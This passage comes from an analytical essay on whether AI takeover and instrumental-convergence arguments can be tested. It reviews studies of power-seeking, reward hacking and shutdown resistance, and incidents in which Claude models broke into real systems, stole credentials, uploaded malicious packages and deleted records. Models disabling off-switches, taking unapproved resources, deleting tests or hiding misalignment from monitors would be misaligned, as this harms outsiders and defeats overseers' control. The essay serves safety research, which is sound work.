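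| Motives | Danger changes a great deal | Systems with bad motives get more dangerous, and systems with good ones don't | Wider access matters a lot with bad motives and little with good ones |

Developers choose a system's training and instructions but can't set its target directly. An agent that gets a new instruction may keep the motives it learned earlier. Testing the first column therefore means training copies of one model towards different ends.

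Commenters on LessWrong have discussed a programming agent that shows how the last two hypotheses differ. The agent might search for whatever makes the software most likely to get written, in which case taking over the world is one option. Or training might have shaped it just to write code, in which case it could follow the argument for a takeover, agree that it was valid, and still continue writing code. The motives hypothesis allows very strong agents of this second kind, while the conditions hypothesis implies that they will be rare.

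### The charge that nothing could refute it

In an early LessWrong discussion of Omohundro's chess robot, one commenter objected that the theory of optimization could explain any sequence of actions, because some goal would always fit, which would mean the theory predicts nothing. Another commenter replied that Omohundro's drives should appear across a wide range of simple goals, if we list goals from the simplest upwards. The first commenter answered that humans don't have simple goals in this sense, so the theory that covers real agents is different from the one that supports Omohundro's argument.

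The objection is sound if people choose the goal after seeing the behavior, but not if they choose it beforehand. Suppose observers infer from the robot's first 500 games that its goal is to win as many games as possible, and predict that it will resist being unplugged. If the robot then lets its owner unplug it, the prediction was wrong, even if observers now decide that its goal was to be unplugged all along.

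Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, which Drago's *Technocalvinism* describes as dedicated to "the full automation of the economy". They therefore have a commercial interest in people worrying less about strong AI. This is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

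Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting that AIs are hiding their motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office.

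The comparison works for coworkers because we know that very few of them are poisoners. We have no such record for a new kind of system. Yudkowsky (2024), in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, imagines a fund that has paid investors back 144% of their money after two years. An honest fund growing by 20% a year could do this, and so could a Ponzi scheme that pays old investors with new investors' money. The payments fit both theories equally well, so choosing between them requires other knowledge about funds. He adds that being easier to refute doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. "This coin always lands heads" is easier to refute than "this coin is fair", but it is a worse guess about a coin you find in the street.

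Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer the charge. An auditor could examine the fund's accounts long before it collapsed, and the two theories predict different findings. Barnett and colleagues are asking for something like that audit.

The investor Marc Andreessen goes further, calling the arguments for AI catastrophe both unfalsifiable and contradictory. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his accusation premise by premise. He objects that the arguments imagine systems able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail them. There is no contradiction if the orthogonality thesis is true, since a system could be very good at choosing means and still have a bad goal.

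### Systems above a threshold

Defenders usually reply that the thesis is about systems above some threshold of ability, so mild behavior by weaker systems is not evidence against it. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

This reply is legitimate when the thesis predicts no difference below the threshold. An AI that already gets 99% of what it wants, like the one in Carlsmith's example, will stay peaceful when its chance of a successful takeover is one in a million, whether its motives are good or terrible. We therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of takeover attempts by such systems.

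The reply doesn't extend to behavior that the thesis predicts in weaker systems. The same AI might have a safe opportunity to take some extra processors or disable a monitor. The gain is smaller than from a takeover, but so is the risk, and the reasoning behind the basic drives applies just as well. If systems that understood such opportunities consistently ignored them, defenders couldn't explain this by saying the systems were too weak to conquer the world.

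The claim that current models provide no evidence about the thesis also goes too far when people apply it only to good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and other bad behavior by current models as support for their view. If bad behavior raises the probability of a hypothesis, good behavior in the same situations has to lower it, though perhaps by less. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that today's behavior is mild, because models often oversell their work and hide problems. A defender of the thesis can use that as evidence, but not while maintaining that current models provide none.

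Defenders of the thesis can also move the threshold. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, gave an unusually clear version of the reply. It argued that language models trained in the usual way were safe at any size, but that the limitation that made them safe would also keep them from making stellar scientific discoveries, so removing it would make them both more able and more dangerous. Language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is at least close to what the essay ruled out. If changes in training have carried these models over the threshold, their behavior is now evidence about the thesis. If they are still below it, the limit on their ability was not the same as the limit on their danger. Raising the threshold to whatever current models can't yet do would avoid both conclusions, but it would also make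 the thesis untestable.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on weak systems must work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. These views are partly compatible, because ability can grow gradually and still reach a point where a failure can't be undone. But gradual growth would let people study systems just below that point, and the thesis should predict something about them.

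### What a threshold must specify

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a closely related thesis, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. In its weak version, extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimization. No real system could refute this version, because any system that behaved well would count as not having optimized hard enough. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization is needed and how that amount depends on the goal.

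To be testable, a threshold needs at least the following:

- a quantity that people can measure without waiting for a disaster
- a value or range for it, published before the test
- the other properties a system must have, such as access to particular tools
- the behavior expected above the threshold, and how often it should occur
- the behavior expected just below it

For example, someone might train agents on ten different targets and put each agent in a simulated company where an attempt to take control of every computer has at least a 90% chance of success. They might predict that, for at least eight of the ten targets, the agent will take control in more than half of trials. If this happened for only three targets, the prediction would have failed.

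Tarsney's results suggest that researchers could measure an agent's chance of near-absolute power instead of its strength. That chance depends on the agent's options. A fairly weak system can have such power in a small simulated world, so testing the prediction wouldn't require a superintelligence. One agent's refusal to seize power wouldn't refute the prediction, since that agent might simply dislike seizing power. But Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power. If most agents refused, we would need another explanation, and the obvious one is their training.

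### Evidence short of a catastrophe

If a catastrophe were the only observation that could confirm the thesis, nobody could use the evidence. The catastrophe also wouldn't show which of the three hypotheses was right, because the system responsible would probably have been strong, had wide access and had motives that allowed the harm.

Some defenders argue that we can predict an endpoint without predicting the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, we can't say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. This is true, but the same theory also predicts that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month. The table shows how several observations should change our confidence in the three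 hypotheses.

| Observation | Strength | Conditions | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems trained towards very different ends all seize control when it is safe to do so | More likely | More likely | Less likely |
| Equally strong systems with the same access behave very differently after different training | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Strong systems with narrow access regularly get around their limits | More likely | Less likely | Little change |
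| Whatever their training, systems do harm only once they have wide access | Less likely | More likely | Less likely |
| With training and access held fixed, stronger systems behave better | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |

### Designing a decisive test

A good test would try every combination of training target, optimization strength and level of access. Four targets, three levels of strength and two levels of access would make 24 combinations. Researchers would run each one many times and record how often the system disabled its off-switch, took resources assigned to others or deceived its overseers. To test the conditions hypothesis in full, they would also have to vary the system's self-model and how open-ended its goals were.

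Tests that compare weak and strong systems would have to ensure that choosing a safe plan over a dangerous one lowers each system's chance of success by the same amount. Suppose a weak system has a 40% chance of success with a safe plan and 90% with a dangerous one, while a strong system has a 90% chance with either. The strong system might behave better only because it doesn't need the dangerous plan. Researchers could remove this problem by giving stronger systems harder tasks, so that giving up the dangerous plan always lowers the chance of success by, say, 20 percentage points.

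The simulated world also has to contain what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that any informative model must meet:

- "Harm", "human" and similar concepts can't be basic building blocks. A world with one button for helping and another for harming would reveal very little.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. Most video games fail this condition because their scenery is inert.
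- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in a racing game doesn't count, even if its captain dies.
- The system must have some way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or using something its designers didn't foresee.
- The designers must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.

A rigorous proof would also require that experts can work out the best strategy for each goal. The real world meets every condition except this one, and each condition makes a model harder to analyze. Experiments don't depend on a proof, but they may require increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the risk, although they think breaking the question into smaller parts could help. The test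 with 24 combinations does this by measuring how danger changes with each factor, without producing the final disaster. Its results would still have to be extrapolated to systems stronger than any tested.

A system might also behave well because it recognizes the test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends modeling powerful misaligned systems as hiding their misalignment until they are confident of winning. It calls this model a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough to use, and allows for "defeaters", reasons to stop relying on such a simplification. One possible defeater would be finding that a system behaves equally well when it has strong evidence that nobody is watching and that its actions are real.

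### Updating on a result

Suppose researchers train ten equally strong models towards different ends and give each the same wide access, a self-model and open-ended goals. Each has a safe opportunity to disable its off-switch, and only two take it. The numbers below are illustrative. The third column gives the chance that three or fewer models would disable their off-switches if the hypothesis were true.

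| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 5.9% |
| Conditions | 40% | 20% | 0.08 | 23.5% |
| Motives | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 70.6% |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by this total gives the last column.

A defender might reply that the models were below the threshold. If that were certain, and the result then had a 60% chance under all three hypotheses, the probabilities wouldn't change. If there is a 50% chance that the models were below it, the result has a chance of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35% under the strength hypothesis and 40% under the conditions hypothesis. The probabilities after the test are then about 15% for strength, 34% for conditions and 51% for motives, so the reply weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it.

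Now suppose eight of the ten models had disabled the switch. On the original estimates, the chance of four or more doing so is 90% under the strength hypothesis, 80% under the conditions hypothesis and 40% under the motives hypothesis. The probability of the strength hypothesis would rise from 20% to about 27%, and that of the conditions hypothesis from 40% to about 48%. A defender who was certain that the models were below the threshold would have to disregard these increases too.

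## What has been observed in AI systems

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies training, strength and access together. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary only one of these, or compare finished models that differ in several ways.

### Written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios. A model describes what it would do in each one, and a second model judges whether the answer includes behavior such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. The first model can't act on its answers, so the benchmark measures only what it proposes.

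Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to test the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B at 16 stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model proposed instrumental behavior in 19 of the 76 scenarios. Its developers then trained it on preferred answers, and after that rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The count rose to 35 after 200 steps of this last phase, then fell to 9 in the finished model.

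The strength hypothesis predicts that the count would keep rising, so the fall is evidence against it. The conditions hypothesis fits better, because gathering resources does little to help a model earn a reward for correct math. But the judging was unreliable. A second judge agreed with the original on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The count for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model also fell, from 27 scenarios to 17, but that version proposed instrumental behavior more often than the smaller one at both points.

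The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behavior far more than the model's size does. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed instrumental behavior 82% of the time when the instruction encouraged it to avoid interruptions and keep control of resources, but only 3% of the time when the instruction told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. With the second instruction, the 4-billion-parameter version did so 4% of the time, a difference of about one scenario. The instruction changed the model's aim but not its abilities, so the result counts against the idea that the target hardly matters.

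Many of the scenarios also suggest the behavior they test for. In one, an AI is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential skeptics plan to attend. The AI is asked whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them, including steps people might not notice. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and similar features explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and that removing the effect of harmful wording didn't change the fall in scores over training. This helps explain the trend, but it doesn't show how often the model would propose such things if nobody suggested them.

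### Agents with working tools

Rates are much lower in tests where a model can act. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The model can scale the service back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

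The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also changed one feature of the tasks at a time.

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is described as critical | 0.0 |
| The permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

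Blocking the approved route increased the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. In Turner's terms, this raised the alignment tax, because an agent that followed the rules now usually could not succeed. The number fell when the shortcut stopped helping, which suggests that agents took it partly because it was useful. Both results support the conditions hypothesis.

The differences between models support the motives hypothesis. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the budget task had no approved solution, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

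*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance tasks. An AI judge flagged power-seeking, such as taking permissions the task didn't require, in 51 of 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags, or 1.4% of all tasks, but checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had not flagged.

Power-seeking was more common when models struggled. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This could be because power was more useful in the longer tasks, but it could also be because the models were confused. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, partly because it started tasks that nobody had assigned yet and used their names to guess what they required.

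Persistence also mattered. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested it. Grok 4 Fast stopped working on hard tasks after four or five turns and had no confirmed power-seeking, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75% to 81% with a corrected power-seeking rate of 1.0%, so greater ability didn't require more power-seeking. Each task allowed only 25 turns, which may have been too few to make gathering extra resources worthwhile.

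Some models also resist shutdown in tests, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions explain much of this.

Other tests found far higher rates. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), ten model variants misbehaved in 22% to 98% of scenarios built around loyalty and self-preservation. The higher rates probably reflect the scenarios at least as much as the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar point about the Palisade chess study, where agents tampered more often when told they couldn't win by playing normally.

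Role-play is another possible explanation. A model that reads an obviously fictional story about a threatened AI may take the story as an instruction to play that part. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting the dilemma in ordinary files, logs and policies. Only 11 of the 1,680 runs showed clear signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and the model took no shortcut in ten of those. The researchers couldn't detect suspicions that a model didn't express.

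Models might also be imitating people or fictional machines they have read about. Imitating a power-hungry robot wouldn't easily explain why shortcuts became rarer when they stopped being useful, but imitating a resourceful employee could, because such an employee takes only the shortcuts that help. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that models respond to incentives than they do about the reason.

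### Misbehavior and capability

Many studies of capability measure reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models built from the same base. V3, which learned mostly from examples, exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The model trained with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws more often at all four developers that offered a comparison. This supports the motives hypothesis, but not conclusively, because reinforcement learning also makes models better at getting rewards.

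Comparisons across more models don't show reward hacking rising steadily with capability. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents of all strengths did well on the tests they could see but worse on hidden tests of the same requirements, and the gap was smaller for stronger models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but higher rates in OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. It also warns that reward hacking might be moving to harder tasks rather than declining.

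*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue a series of misaligned actions. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 91% of the time and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet only about 76%, probably because Haiku's safety training was more recent. But most models mentioned the earlier misbehavior less than 10% of the time.

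These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that danger rises with strength regardless of training. But they don't measure the effect of strength alone, because newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. For this reason, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates. Developers may also train models against known tests, which would improve the models' scores more than their behavior elsewhere.

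### Steady errors and scattered errors

The argument's first step assumes that a strong optimization process pursues one target consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models are when they fail. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low variance.

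Suppose the right answer is 10. A small model answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half, so its average is 12. Its squared bias and its variance are both 4, which gives an error of 8 and an incoherence of 50%. A larger model answers 9 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is still 4, so its error falls to 5 while its incoherence rises to 80%. The larger model is more accurate, but a larger share of its error is random.

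Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar.

As Qwen3 models increased in size, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

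Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This weakens the strength hypothesis and the conditions hypothesis, which both rely on consistent pursuit of a goal. But the tasks they studied had clear right answers, and they believed that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, better models could stop making other errors but keep the one caused by the wrong reward. The thesis is mainly about such cases. Developers can also reduce random errors by averaging several answers, though this rarely works for irreversible actions.

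### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must hack a fictional target and find a secret piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

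| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and entered a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
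| An internal research model | Broke into neighboring systems after its own target shut down | Decided the internet was a replica, then recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it couldn't abandon its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |

The task of finding the secret text led Mythos 5 to seek money, much as Omohundro's argument predicts. It needed an email account to upload its package and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it used a free email service. Fifteen outside systems later installed the package, and one of them leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the database. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models sought resources for anything beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done.

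Anthropic first reported in July that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but it now considers that explanation too generous. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet about 1% of the time. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the surrounding context, they judged 79% of it to be real.

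Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. When it strengthened the evidence at one point that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. The model abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when told explicitly that it had reached a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

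A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. It didn't hide its actions, but its stated beliefs don't reliably explain why it acted.

### Target, strength or access

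The target alone doesn't explain the incidents, because finding a secret piece of text is a bounded goal that doesn't require harming outsiders. But the exercises told the models to hack something, and Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents therefore don't show that a model booking a restaurant table would do the same.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, but the configuration mistake doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorized actions. Models can also gain access they weren't given. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according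 to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These breakouts are some evidence for the strength hypothesis, which predicts that narrow access only delays a strong system.

A weak model couldn't have carried out these attacks, but strength doesn't explain why models behaved differently in the same situation. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement. It is cautious about the result because the models acted harmfully only after saying that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

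Giving a model a way to stop also made a large difference. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed its run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The evidence best fits a mixture of the conditions and motives hypotheses. Access and ability made the break-ins possible, while training and instructions strongly affected whether a model went ahead with them.

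Selective reporting makes it hard to say how common such behavior is. Companies have little reason to publish uneventful runs and may prefer not to publish embarrassing ones. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, but many of those runs would have given the model no chance to attack anyone. The company was also investigating its own products. It has asked METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

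### Minsky's machine and the Riemann proof

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The machine might turn all of Earth's resources into computers to help it find a proof. The example illustrates the thesis well because few goals seem less likely to harm anyone.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, and Harrison Dupré (2026) puts it at more than 250,000 pages in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. It is probably longer than all the code people had ever written in Lean, a language for computer-checked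 mathematics. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof-checking programs that every step was valid.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach, though by Alpöge's own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. As far as anyone has reported, Claude used only the computing power that Anthropic gave it.

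The proof counts against the simplest reading of Minsky's example, that anything strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis would endanger people in the attempt. Almost no text of that length is a valid proof, so finding one takes very strong optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. The proof still counts against this reading despite Alpöge's guidance, because the thesis covers any optimization process, including a person and a machine working together.

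The proof is much weaker evidence against the conditional version of the thesis. Claude's task had an end, and a program could check when Claude had reached it, so Claude had almost no doubt left to reduce, unlike the broomstick filling a cauldron. It also had enough computing power, so seizing more would have gained it little. Minsky's machine needs more computing power than it has, and in that respect it is closer to the agents in *Instrumental Choices* whose approved route no longer worked, or to the research model whose target had shut down.

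Yudkowsky sees the proof as a warning. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to work on anything people can reliably test, including improving AI itself, and compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. This is a reasonable concern about what the methods could do next, but it doesn't depend on Claude having behaved like Minsky's machine. To test the conditional version, researchers could give a model a theorem it can't prove with the computing power it has, and a way to take more.
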